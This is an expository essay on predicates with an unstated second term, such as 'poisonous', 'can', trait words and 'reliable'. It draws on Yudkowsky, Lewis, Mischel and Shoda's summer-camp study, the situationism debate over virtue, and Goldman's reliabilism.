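"Poisonous" needs a creature as well as a substance, though speakers often mention only the substance. The AI researcher and essayist Yudkowsky (2008), in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, describes how this can mislead. His example comes from old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. An artist called Fred thinks that of course the monster would prefer her to its own kind, since she has soft skin and not slimy scales. Fred has taken a function of two arguments

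attractiveness(admirer, entity)

and treated it as a function of the entity alone. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a building is on the left or the right side of the road, independently of which way anyone is travelling.

One remedy is to always state both terms. Another is to accept that Fred and the monster each have a one-place function and use the same word for it. Currying, named after the mathematician Haskell Curry, connects the two remedies. It supplies one argument to a function and gives back a function of the remaining arguments. For instance, supplying 2 to addition gives a function that adds 2 to any number. In the same way, attractiveness(Fred, ·) is a function of the entity alone. In Yudkowsky's made-up figures, the woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, while a slime mould scores 3 on the monster's. Fred and the monster could agree on all these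 numbers and still pursue different partners.

Filling in a predicate's missing term makes it one-place, but doesn't by itself make it intrinsic. Yudkowsky says that the woman "intrinsically" has 5 units on Fred's scale, but her score isn't intrinsic in the philosophers' sense. It depends partly on clothing and signs of status, and a perfect duplicate of her could have different clothes and no status. In the road example, once we fix the direction of travel as north, "on the left" needs no further term, but it is still extrinsic, since an identical building could stand across the road. With "poisonous", fixing the creature does leave an intrinsic property, or something close to one.

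It also matters whether the term picks out a particular thing or a role that different things can fill. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* applies the idea to Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. The word "water" picks out XYZ there if it means whatever clear liquid fills the local rivers, but Twin Earth has no water if the word means the substance in our own rivers. "The front door" has the same two readings. Shoemaker's key loses its disposition when the locksmith changes the lock if the phrase means whatever lock is on the door at the time, but keeps it if the phrase means, as Molnar preferred, the kind of lock that is there now. Much of the dispute about the key is over which reading to use.

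A speaker can safely leave out the second term when it would make no difference, or when everyone present fills in the same one. Cyanide is poisonous to nearly every animal, so a vet and a doctor can both call it poisonous without saying to which animal. In the kitchen of a family whose son is allergic to peanuts, "these biscuits are fine" means that they are fine for him. But the claim can mislead someone who fills in a different term, such as a guest with a milk allergy who finds the biscuits in a tin marked "fine".

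Suppose a mountain guide calls a path easy and a man with a bad knee says that it isn't. If the guide means "for people who walk every weekend" and the man means "for me", they don't disagree about the path, and asking "for whom?" will show this. But they may still argue about whether the tourist leaflet should label the path "easy". That is a disagreement about which walkers the leaflet should serve, so measuring the gradient again won't settle it.

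### What a person can do

"Can" also has a missing term. A concert pianist on a train can play the piano in the sense that she has the skill, but she can't play it there because there is no piano. Philosophers say she has the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability. An overview from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, defines general abilities as those an agent has independently of her situation, and specific abilities as what she can do in a particular situation.

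The general ability resembles fragility, since a duplicate of the pianist would have it even on a desert island. The specific ability resembles the town's vulnerability, since the pianist lacks it but a duplicate of her in a concert hall would have it. As with Shoemaker's key, even the general ability depends partly on surroundings. If every piano in the world came to have its keys in reverse order, we could say that she had lost the ability to play the piano, or that she still had the ability to play pianos of the old kind.

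In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argued that to say something can happen is to say that it is possible together with certain facts, and that context usually determines which ones. Given only the facts about their throats and nervous systems, Lewis could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't. But if we also hold fixed that Lewis had never learnt Finnish, he couldn't speak it.

Lewis resolved a puzzle about Tim, a time traveller who goes back to 1921 to kill his grandfather, by treating what Tim can do as relative to a set of facts. Tim has a rifle, a clear shot and plenty of practice, so he can kill his grandfather relative to those facts, but not relative to a larger set that includes the grandfather's survival. Lewis thought both statements were true and compatible. The larger set is a strange one to choose, though, because if we always included the fact that a person didn't do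 something, nobody could ever do anything that they don't do.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, turns Lewis's remark into a definition:

Relative to certain facts, A can F if and only if those facts are compatible with A's doing F.

Garrett takes "compatible" to mean logically compatible and objects that the definition then allows too much. There is no contradiction in someone speaking Finnish without ever having learnt it, or in an ape with an ordinary ape's larynx speaking it. One could reply by including the laws of nature among the facts held fixed. This probably rules out the ape, but not the untrained human, since no law of nature prevents a person from producing a perfect Finnish sentence by luck. To exclude him, the definition has to require more than producing the right sounds.

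The definition also implies that holding more facts fixed can remove an ability but never add one, because if doing F is compatible with a large set of facts, it is compatible with any smaller set taken from it. Suppose a general ability is what someone can do relative to facts about her alone, and a specific ability is what she can do when we add facts about her surroundings. Then anyone with a specific ability would also have the corresponding general ability. But a child pulling a rope that runs through enough pulleys can lift a grand piano, and nobody would say she has a general ability to lift pianos.

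A general ability seems to require success across a reasonable range of surroundings, something like Manley and Wasserman's suitable proportion of cases. The pianist would succeed at most pianos she sat down to, but the child lacks the general ability because she would fail with nearly every piano she tried to lift. A specific ability concerns only the case at hand. This explains how someone can have either kind without the other, though the account has the same problem as theirs of how to weigh the cases.

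### Abilities and trying

Maier and Kikkert (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities*, use "power" as a general term for both dispositions and abilities. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter asks how the two are related. Both can lie dormant, but not every disposition is an ability. An academic may be disposed to take on more than her fair share of departmental duties, or to let an implicit bias affect her judgement, but we wouldn't call these abilities.

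One of the two answers Vetter examines comes from the debate about free will and goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore. It picks out abilities by their stimulus:

x has the ability to A if and only if x is disposed to A when x tries to A.

On this view, Michael Phelps has the ability to swim 200 metres in under two minutes because he would do it if he tried. The academic's bias is not an ability, because it doesn't depend on her trying to be biased. The word "disposed" also allows for the pianist on the train, who would fail if she tried to play there, because a disposition can be present without the conditions for showing it.

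The EPFL overview mentions a well-known objection to the "would if she tried" approach. Suppose a woman fears spiders so much that she can't even try to pick one up. If she did try, she would easily succeed, so by this definition she has the ability. Yet many people would say she can't pick up a spider. One could drop the attempt from the definition and treat an ability as a possibility, as Vetter does with dispositions in general. But it is also possible for Peter to speak French, since he would learn it if he moved to Lyon, so this approach must distinguish what a person can already do from what she could become able to do.

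Distinguishing general from specific ability doesn't settle the case of the spider. The pianist lacks the specific ability to play because there is no piano on the train, and she will have it back when she gets home. But the woman's fear goes wherever she goes, and a perfect duplicate of her would have it too. We could say that she has the ability and her fear masks it, or that the fear is part of what she is like and leaves her without the ability.

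## What people are like: traits and if-then patterns

The woman who can't pick up a spider may climb cliffs at weekends and contradict her boss in meetings. Someone who calls her brave could mean that she shows more courage than most people overall, even counting how she reacts to spiders. Or they could be summarizing only what she does on cliffs and in meetings, leaving spiders out.

Psychologists have argued for decades about two readings of trait claims such as "she is aggressive". On one reading, the claim means that she tends to behave aggressively more than most people do, across all the situations of her life. On the other, it stands for a cluster of if-then statements, such as "if another child teases her, she hits him" and "if an adult warns her, she swears". Jack Wright and Walter Mischel proposed the if-then reading in *A Conditional Approach to Dispositional Constructs* (1987).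 They thought psychologists should measure how often a person acts aggressively in a given kind of situation, rather than overall.

The general reading of a trait claim averages a person's responses across situations, while the if-then reading gives the response to each situation separately. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is harsh with people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. If "aggressive" describes a general tendency, it is equally true of both, but anyone about to work under one of them would want to know which pattern he shows.

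### Consistency from one situation to another

If people have general tendencies, someone who is unusually honest in one situation should be unusually honest in others too. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this by giving thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting was often honest in another.

Theodore Newcomb (1929) got a similar result for extraversion. He studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals. According to Mischel, the average correlation between two situations was about .14, on a scale where 1 means the boys kept the same relative positions in both and 0 means a boy's position in one did not help predict his position in the other. Mischel says the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become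 a social psychologist.

A correlation of this kind is low when people change places in the ranking from one situation to another, so that the boy who talks most at meals is among the quietest on a hike. People can act differently in different places without lowering the correlation. Nearly everyone is louder at a party than at a funeral, but the correlation would still be perfect if people ranked in the same order of loudness at both.

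Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) turned such results into a crisis for the field. He had read many studies in which personality tests failed to predict what people did. Mischel (2009) recalls that he then met the same problem as a consultant helping to select the first Peace Corps volunteers. In the book he coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between a questionnaire measure of a trait and behaviour measured in some other way. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, notes that Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to .40.

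A textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, points out that a critic of traits must show both that .40 is the true limit on the correlation between traits and behavior and that it is low. Funder argues that it isn't low. When there are two possible outcomes, a correlation of this size lets one predict the right one 65% to 70% of the time, and some of the best-known demonstrations of the power of situations have effects no larger. That accuracy would help an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it is less useful to a parent who wants to know whether one particular child will hit his sister this afternoon.

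### The summer-camp study

Mischel came to think that psychologists had been looking for the wrong kind of consistency. He, Yuichi Shoda and Wright looked for a different kind in a large study at another summer camp. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes the method and results.

The camp was a residential treatment programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as woodwork or the dining hall, but a finding about woodwork is of little use where nobody does any. So the camp researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether the other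 person was an adult or a child. The researchers then chose five situations:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child "time out", which meant missing the group's activity for a while
- another child approached in a friendly way
- an adult praised the child

Observers followed the children through the six-week summer, for an average of 167 hours per child, and recorded how they behaved in these situations. The researchers then standardised the scores within each situation. A child who scored 0 for verbal aggression when teased was as verbally aggressive in that situation as the average child at the camp, and a child who scored 1 was one standard deviation above that average. Nearly all children are more aggressive when teased than when praised. Standardising removes this shared difference and leaves only how far each child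 departs from the average in each situation.

Next they divided the occasions into two sets and calculated each child's five scores separately for each set. The correlation between a child's two profiles is called the profile stability. Child 9, whose profile stability was .89, was over two standard deviations more verbally aggressive than average when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28, whose profile stability was .49, was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not particularly aggressive after a warning.

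The researchers averaged these stabilities over all the children, first for the five situations and then for the three unpleasant ones alone.

| Behaviour | Mean stability, five situations | Mean stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | Not computed | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |

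They could not compute a figure for physical aggression over all five situations because only one child all summer was physically aggressive when praised. The figures for whining and prosocial talk in the right-hand column are too small to rule out chance, but all the others are statistically significant. Children therefore differed reliably in which unpleasant situations prompted aggression or compliance, not just in whether they reacted badly to anything unpleasant.

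### Why a purely general trait predicts zero

Suppose each child had only a general level of aggressiveness. A child's standardised score in situation s on one set of occasions t would then be that level plus noise. To allow for a pattern as well, add a term for what is peculiar to that child in that situation:

z(x, s, t) = T(x) + P(x, s) + e(x, s, t)

Here T is the child's general level, P is the pattern and e is noise, which differs from one set of occasions to the next. Correlating a child's two profiles compares only their shapes, because a correlation subtracts each profile's average. T is the same in all five situations, so it drops out. If there is no pattern, only noise remains, and the noise on one set of occasions is unrelated to the noise on the other, so the stabilities should average zero.

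If there is a pattern, the expected stability is roughly

variance of P / (variance of P + variance of e)

A mean correlation of .47 suggests that a little under half of the variation within a typical child's profile recurred when the researchers observed the child again. For prosocial talk, about a fifth did. The rest was noise, or at least change that couldn't be predicted from the earlier occasions. These are estimates for the group. A correlation over five points can easily be high or low by chance, so the .89 for Child 9 is weaker evidence about that child than it looks.

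The prediction of zero also assumes that a general trait shows equally well in every situation. If praise rarely brings out anyone's aggression, a generally aggressive child might be far above average when teased and only slightly above it when praised, again and again. His profile would be stable even though he had no pattern of his own. This may explain some of the stability at the camp, but probably not Child 9's profile. A general tendency could leave an aggressive child closer to the average in some situations, but it wouldn't explain why he fell below it. Mischel reports that such reversals were common enough for a child's rank to change predictably from one type of situation to another.

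The study is also limited because both sets of occasions took place at one camp, among the same people. If the counsellor who usually warned Child 9 was sarcastic, the outbursts may have been partly a response to him, and might have stopped under a different counsellor. The pattern would then belong to the child in those surroundings, like the key's power to open a particular door. The children were also there because of behaviour problems, so their patterns may have been more pronounced than those of other children.

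### What could produce a mixed pattern

Mischel and Shoda use a single system to explain patterns that can seem like separate habits, such as a child being aggressive with friendly children and mild with stern adults. The system is made up of the person's ways of interpreting situations, expectations, feelings, goals and skills. Each feature of a situation activates some of these, which then activate or inhibit others. The connections stay the same while the behaviour changes. For example, a child who expects other children to trick him may interpret a friendly approach as the start of a trick, and attack.

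On this theory, whether two occasions count as the same situation depends partly on the person. Someone sensitive to rejection might get upset when her partner criticises her and also when he reads the paper at breakfast, because she takes both as signs that he's losing interest. An outsider who classified the two occasions by place or activity would find no pattern.

The theory may also help explain how students see themselves. Mischel and Philip Peake had repeatedly observed 63 college students in situations that called for conscientiousness, in class, in the dormitory and in the library. Some students thought they were consistently conscientious or unconscientious, but their rank among the students was no steadier across kinds of situation than that of students who thought they varied. When Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, they found that the students who saw themselves as consistent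 had a profile stability of nearly .5, while the others had almost none. The first group may have been right about themselves if they had noticed that they always behaved the same way in a particular kind of situation, such as in the library.

### Later studies of if-then patterns

Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral consistency in the digital age*, repeated the camp study's analysis on 28,692 days of phone use records from 780 people, treating each of 21 apps as a situation. Two days' profiles of how many times a person opened each app correlated at .73 on average if both days came from the same person and at .30 if they came from different people. For time spent on each app, the correlations were .81 and .49. Given a seventh day, a statistical model trained on six days of each person's use could identify the right person out of all 780 more than a third of the time.

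These correlations are much higher than the camp's, but the comparison makes the phone results look stronger than they are. Different people's profiles already resembled each other, so the useful figure is the gap between .73 and .30. Some people presumably never use WhatsApp, which would make their profiles stable without showing much about how they respond to anything. People also choose which apps to open, whereas being teased at the camp depended on someone else.

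In a 2023 study of habits, *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, participants rated how regularly they performed 80 behaviours. Agreement between participants was only about .30. Yet models fitted to each person separately explained a median of about 75% of the variation in that person's ratings, so the differences between people were not just due to careless answers. The ratings were self-reports, however, and may not match what people did.

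Recent work on adults is mixed. Darolia and Tyagi (2025), in *Person-Situation-Behaviour Triad*, observed people in pairs and reported strong consistency across situations in most of the behaviours they measured, which fits the older picture of general traits better than Newcomb's data did. Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues, in *Cultural differences in the personality triad* (2026), found some of the expected interactions between people's traits and features of situations, but they were small. These small effects are limited evidence against the if-then view, because two equally extraverted people can have opposite patterns, and an analysis that sorts people by how extraverted they are will not detect this.

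Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, asked how much people's behaviour and feelings depend on the situations they meet and how much on the way they interpret them. Of two commuters in the same traffic jam, one may feel trapped while the other enjoys the music. The researchers studied 189 people in standardised online group discussions and asked 1,596 others to report on their daily lives. In both studies, people's momentary behaviour and feelings varied with how they saw the situation. In daily life, these links also depended on company, place and activity, and some reversed. This supports Mischel and Shoda's emphasis on interpretation, but it also makes if-then statements harder to check, because the "if" may describe something only the person can see.

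### What averages can predict

Seymour Epstein defended general traits in 1979 by arguing that a single act is a poor measure of anyone. If r is the average correlation between two situations, the correlation between an average over n situations and an average over n others is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With Newcomb's r of .14 and 21 situations, it gives 2.94/3.80, or about .77. So the data that led Newcomb to leave personality research imply that some boys were reliably more extraverted than others on the whole. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) also found, from 3,512 reports by 42 people at random moments, that single responses were seldom very consistent from one situation to another, but average levels were.

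Averages don't predict single acts nearly as well. On the same assumptions, the correlation between an average over n situations and behaviour in one new situation is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

For Newcomb's boys this is about .33, and averaging over more situations can't raise it above √r, which is about .37. So even if we knew exactly how extraverted a boy is overall, most of his behaviour at tomorrow's dinner would be unexplained. Both formulas treat every pair of situations as equally related, which isn't true of real situations, but they explain how Epstein and Mischel could both be right about the same boys.

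In William Fleeson's studies, people carried a small device for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, for instance on how extraverted it was from 1 to 7. Each person's ratings form a distribution, which shows both her average and how much she varies. As Westra summarises the result in *Getting to know you*, a moderately extraverted person is likely to be very extraverted and very introverted at different times in a single week, but has much the same average and spread of ratings from one week to the next. On this view, calling someone extraverted describes where her distribution lies on the scale.

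However, the distribution doesn't show which situations the behavior occurred in. It can show that a man was withdrawn for a third of the week, but not that this happened whenever his father was in the room. Mischel and Shoda compare someone who averages behavior to a meteorologist who knows that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but doesn't try to forecast the weather. Averages are useful to someone choosing a roommate, since she will live with him through every sort of day, but someone planning to bring up the unpaid rent tonight needs to know how he reacts to being asked for money.

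Researchers disagree about how much the forecast adds. Funder cites a 2008 study by Marc Fournier and colleagues in which people's average levels had a stability of around .80 and their if-then patterns about .30. He notes that the second figure is the same size as the old personality coefficient. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a pattern is what remains after subtracting the average, so noise makes up more of it. Funder grants this, but he wants evidence that the patterns also predict something important. General traits can already predict health, success at work and length of life.

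He also worries about dividing traits ever more narrowly. Suppose Mary is dominant at work but not at home, and at home she gives way about dinner but not about money. A psychologist could go on dividing until each trait covered a single kind of occasion, and every step would improve the predictions. But saying that Mary dominates business meetings because she has a tendency to dominate them is another dormitive virtue explanation. A general trait goes beyond the evidence for it, because someone who infers from Mary's many friends that she is extraverted will also expect her to like loud music, and may be wrong. Mischel and Shoda's theory can meet this objection where it groups occasions by what they mean to Mary, provided there is evidence for that meaning besides how she behaves on those occasions.

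### Seminarians in a hurry

Philosophers took up these experiments because of their bearing on virtues, which are good traits of character such as honesty and compassion. In *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), Gilbert Harman argued that ordinary people may be wrong to believe in character traits at all. John Doris was more moderate in *Lack of Character* (2002). He argued as follows:

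1. If most people had general traits such as compassion, they would behave compassionately in a wide range of situations that call for it.
2. Experiments show that small changes in the situation greatly alter whether people do so.
3. So most people do not have such traits.

Doris allowed that people have "local" traits, which are reliable only in a narrow kind of situation. Someone might be honest in exams but not about her expenses.

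*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), by John Darley and Daniel Batson, describes one of the main experiments in this debate. They asked 40 students at a theological seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, and the others about jobs for seminary graduates. Darley and Batson told some students that they had time to spare, some that they were just on time, and some that they were late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no significant difference, and measures of the students' religious outlook didn't predict who would stop.

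Westra objects that an experiment like this can't test whether people have stable traits, because it reports averages over groups. Each student met the man once, in one condition. If the three groups were alike to begin with, the percentages would fit a population in which 10% would stop even when late, another 35% would stop unless they were late, another 18% would stop only with time to spare, and 37% would never stop. These students would have stable differences in compassion and would rank in the same order every time. The percentages would fit equally well if every student had the same chance of stopping in any given condition.

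This is a good reply to anyone who infers that people don't differ stably in compassion. It is less effective against Doris, because a stable ranking is compatible with hardly anyone being compassionate. To be compassionate, as to be fragile, is to meet some standard and not just to have a place in a ranking. Nine out of ten late students walked past a man who seemed to be ill, and a defender can't blame abnormal conditions, since people are often late. The percentages are rough because there were only 40 students, but they count against the idea that most people would stop in such a case.

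In *Errors about Errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan questioned Hartshorne and May's choice of test. An experimenter can measure honesty only if honesty clearly requires a particular act, nothing in the situation excuses the person from it, and the person sees the situation the same way the experimenter does. A child who pockets loose change left on a table may not think of it as stealing. Her behaviour would then look inconsistent to Hartshorne and May, even though she did nothing she regarded as dishonest.

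Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), argued that the experiments test the wrong kind of trait. They test for a habit of behaving in a typical way, such as helping, more or less regardless of the circumstances. Philosophers in the tradition of Plato and Aristotle used "character" to mean how a person reasons about what to do in light of all her aims and beliefs. Darley and Batson had themselves suggested that the late students were torn between helping the man in the doorway and helping the experimenter who was relying on them. If so, walking on showed how they settled that conflict, and it might have come from conscientiousness more than callousness.

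### Is a virtue unconditional?

The dispute depends partly on what a virtuous person is supposed to do in every condition. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who borrows a weapon from a friend who then goes mad. Returning what one has borrowed is usually just, but returning the weapon would be wrong. Aristotle's good-tempered man gets angry, but at the right things, with the right people and for the right length of time. A man who never got angry would respond more uniformly across situations, but Aristotle would think worse of him.

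So a virtue isn't unconditional in the sense that the behaviour is the same everywhere. What stays the same is the fit between the behaviour and what the situation requires. If h(c) is what honesty requires in condition c, then a perfectly honest person x satisfies

b(x, c) = h(c) for every c

This claim has no exceptions, although both sides of the equation change from one condition to the next. But it can become empty, just as "under normal conditions" can, if a defender of virtue says after every failure to help that compassion didn't require help just then. To avoid this, the defender has to work out what compassion requires without looking at what the person did.

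Hurry is a difficult case because being late is sometimes a good reason not to stop and help. A 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin largely avoids this problem. They reported that people who had just found a coin in a phone booth were far more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. Nobody thinks that finding a coin affects what kindness requires. If most people's helpfulness depended on such things, that would be good evidence that they lack the virtue of kindness. However, a later attempt to repeat the result failed.

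A virtue can therefore depend on conditions that are reasons, such as the friend's madness, but it should not depend on conditions that aren't, such as a lucky coin. Defenders can accept that few people meet this standard, since Aristotle thought virtue was hard to achieve. But if hardly anybody is compassionate, compassion explains little of what ordinary people do. People use a lower standard in everyday praise. They call a colleague kind if she usually helps, and they don't change their minds the first time she hurries past someone.

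### How people talk about traits

People often include conditions when they describe someone they know well, as the children and staff at the camp did. Wright and Mischel analysed those interviews in *Conditional Hedges and the Intuitive Psychology of Traits* (1988). Children tended to qualify a trait with words like "sometimes", while adults more often specified when the behaviour occurred, as in "he gets aggressive when other kids tease him". Specifying the condition helps a listener predict the exceptions to a trait, while "sometimes" only indicates that there are some.

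A trait word can imply particular conditions even when none are stated. In their 1987 paper, Wright and Mischel compared observers' judgments of children with how the children behaved in different situations. The children judged aggressive differed most predictably from the others in situations that demanded more social skill or self-control than they had, and they were not aggressive everywhere. If a boy is described as aggressive, it is therefore more reasonable to expect trouble when he loses a game than at story time.

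Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel (2005), in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, tested this understanding in three studies. In the first, participants linked each of five common trait words, including "friendly" and "shy", with its own if-then pattern. In the second, participants who learnt a person's stable pattern used it to infer her motives, then judged her traits from those motives. The third extended the result to broad traits such as extraversion. If someone is warm to her boss and cold to the cleaner, most people would suspect her of flattering the boss rather than average the two and call her moderately friendly.

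### Judging character from a single act

Other experiments suggest that people give conditions too little weight. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, review evidence that people infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation fully explains. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students an essay for or against Fidel Castro. They told some students that the writer had chosen his side, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. An assigned essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion, but students still tended to think that he believed what he had written, though much less strongly than when he had chosen his side.

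Westra describes a similar result from a quiz game in which Lee Ross and colleagues randomly assigned people to invent difficult questions or try to answer them. Observers rated the questioners as more intelligent than the people answering, even though anyone can seem intelligent by asking about things they happen to know.

Gilbert and Malone think several mistakes produce this bias. An observer may not notice the situation, or may underestimate how strongly it would affect most people. His expectations may make the behaviour look more extreme than it was. Or he may assume at first that the act reflects the person, and then correct too little. Knowing about the debate coach, as the students did, prevents only the first mistake.

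These findings need not conflict with those of Kammrath and colleagues. A student who reads one essay sees only one entry in the writer's profile and can't tell what the writer would say to a different coach, whereas Kammrath's participants could see how the behaviour changed with the situation. Westra argues that people judge character badly from one act by a stranger for the same reason they see badly in the dark, and that their judgements become much more accurate with longer acquaintance. Funder doubts that people underestimate situations in general. If they did, they would keep being surprised by how easily a small change at home or in a classroom improves other people's behaviour, and parents and teachers more often find the opposite.

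People who never saw the original act can still pick up a mistake from a trait word used on its own. When the observer of the quiz later says that the contestant "isn't very bright," he leaves out the rigged questions, and his listener has no way to know about them.

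## Reliability and the conditions it is relative to

A bare description like the quiz observer's leaves out the conditions behind it, and engineers try to prevent this by including the conditions in the definition of "reliable". Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary of standard engineering terms, defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time interval and under given conditions. The conditions include how people operate the item, the stress on it, its environment and its maintenance.

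This definition leaves the required performance, the time interval and the conditions to be specified. A second entry in Electropedia quantifies the ability as R(t₁, t₂), the probability that the item performs as required from time t₁ to time t₂ under given conditions.

The claim "this pump is reliable" omits the probability of failure, the period and the operating conditions. Suppose a pump has a 99% chance of running for a month without failing, however old it is. Its reliability is 99% over a month, about 89% over a year and about 30% over ten years, since 0.99¹²⁰ is about 0.30. If pumping hot water lowers the monthly figure to 95%, the yearly figure falls to about 54%. A salesman could therefore truthfully call the pump "99% reliable" to a customer who will need a replacement within months.

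Engineers also usually assume that the item works at the start of the interval. The 99% therefore doesn't cover pumps that arrive broken, although a buyer who hears "reliable" probably thinks it does.

### Reliable ways of forming beliefs

Philosophers call ways of forming beliefs "reliable", usually without stating the conditions the reliability is relative to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Frank Ramsey held that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process, in work published posthumously in 1931. Under process reliabilism, the best-known theory of this kind, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

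In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain justification without relying on related ideas such as evidence or good reasons. He first argued that the explanation must mention what causes a belief. For example, someone might believe a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. The belief couldn't have been false, since mathematical truths are necessarily true, but it isn't justified.

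Goldman then noted that beliefs caused by wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization are often false, while those caused by perception, memory or good reasoning are mostly true. He proposed that beliefs in the second group are justified because the processes that cause them are reliable. He didn't require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. He left the necessary success rate vague because the everyday idea of justification is vague.

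The theory also explains why justification comes in degrees. Jones's belief that he has seen a mountain goat is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he glimpsed the animal far away, because people make more mistakes about distant animals.

Even perfect logic can't be expected to turn false premises into true conclusions, so the reliability of reasoning needs its own condition, which is that the premises are true. Goldman called a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs fed into it are true.

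Goldman also left open whether a "tendency" to produce true beliefs is a matter of how often a process in fact succeeds or of how often it would succeed in other possible situations. He thought people seldom distinguish the two because they assume the rates are about the same. The hardest cases for his theory are those where the rates differ.

### Reliable where?

A man driving through farmland sees a barn in good light and correctly believes that it is a barn. But the locals have put up façades all over the area that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. The usual verdict is that he doesn't know it is a barn.

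Goldman discussed this case in a 1976 paper on perceptual knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held there that a person knows something by perception only if her experience lets her distinguish the truth from all the relevant alternatives. A façade is a relevant alternative in this district, but a deceiving demon is not.

The driver's success rate depends on the area over which we measure it. Suppose the district contains one barn and 19 façades. If he took every barn-like object there for a barn, he would be right 5% of the time. Over the whole country he would be right nearly always. In the field in front of him, which contains the barn and no façades, he would be right every time. All three figures are correct, and his eyes work equally well in each case.

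The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *local* reliability, in situations close to the one in question, from *global* reliability, over all or many uses of a process. This allows a reliabilist to say that the driver's belief is justified, because his way of recognising barns is globally reliable, but isn't knowledge, because that method is locally unreliable. The reliabilist still has to explain why the relevant locality is the district and not the field.

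The time interval is also unstated. If the locals put up the façades last night, the driver's method was reliable in the district yesterday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frise (2018) with pressing this problem. Weather forecasts are more accurate than they were twenty years ago, so a theory that evaluates forecast-based beliefs has to specify which years count.

The other famous case changes the whole world, not just one district. Imagine a twin who has had exactly the same experiences as you since birth and reasons exactly as you do. A demon produces her experiences, however, so nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised the case against reliabilism in 1983. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument as follows:

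1. The twin's beliefs are no less justified than yours.
2. The processes that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. They say the twin is blameless, or has an excuse, but isn't justified, much as someone who couldn't have known the relevant facts can do something forbidden without being at fault. Critics find it hard to accept that she is less justified than you are, when she has weighed everything available to her just as carefully. Most reliabilists have tried to keep both the critics' view of the twin and the theory by changing where a process has to be reliable.

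### From normal worlds to normal functioning

Goldman had already considered the opposite case in 1979, in which a kind demon makes people's wishes come true. Wishful thinking would then be a reliable way of forming beliefs, but it is odd to call those beliefs justified. He suggested counting only success in an environment that nobody is manipulating, or only success in our own world. He then noted that a kind demon might soon start granting wishes in our world, which would make wishful thinking reliable here too.

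In 1986 he proposed that a justified belief must come from a process that is reliable in *normal worlds*, which are possible worlds where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. We believe that perception is a good guide to our surroundings, so it is reliable in every normal world. The twin relies on perception, so her beliefs are justified even though her perception is unreliable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this answer never caught on and that Goldman himself was dissatisfied with it. One objection is that it rules out too much. We believe that nobody is clairvoyant, so clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds. People in a world where clairvoyance worked as well as sight does here could therefore never gain justified beliefs by using it. Another objection is that the account makes our own general beliefs trivially justified, because they set the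 standard. It is also unclear which general beliefs count, since many very different worlds would fit a short list of them and a process might be reliable in only some of those worlds.

By 1988 Goldman had replaced normal worlds with two kinds of justification. A belief is *strongly* justified only if the process behind it is reliable in the environment where the person formed it. It is *weakly* justified if the process is unreliable there but the person is blameless. So your beliefs are strongly justified and your twin's weakly. Laurence BonJour replied that this doesn't capture the intuition that your twin is at least as justified as you are, because weak justification is a lesser status. Blamelessness also seems too easy to achieve. A victim of brainwashing may be blameless, but your twin's beliefs seem to have more in their favour than his.

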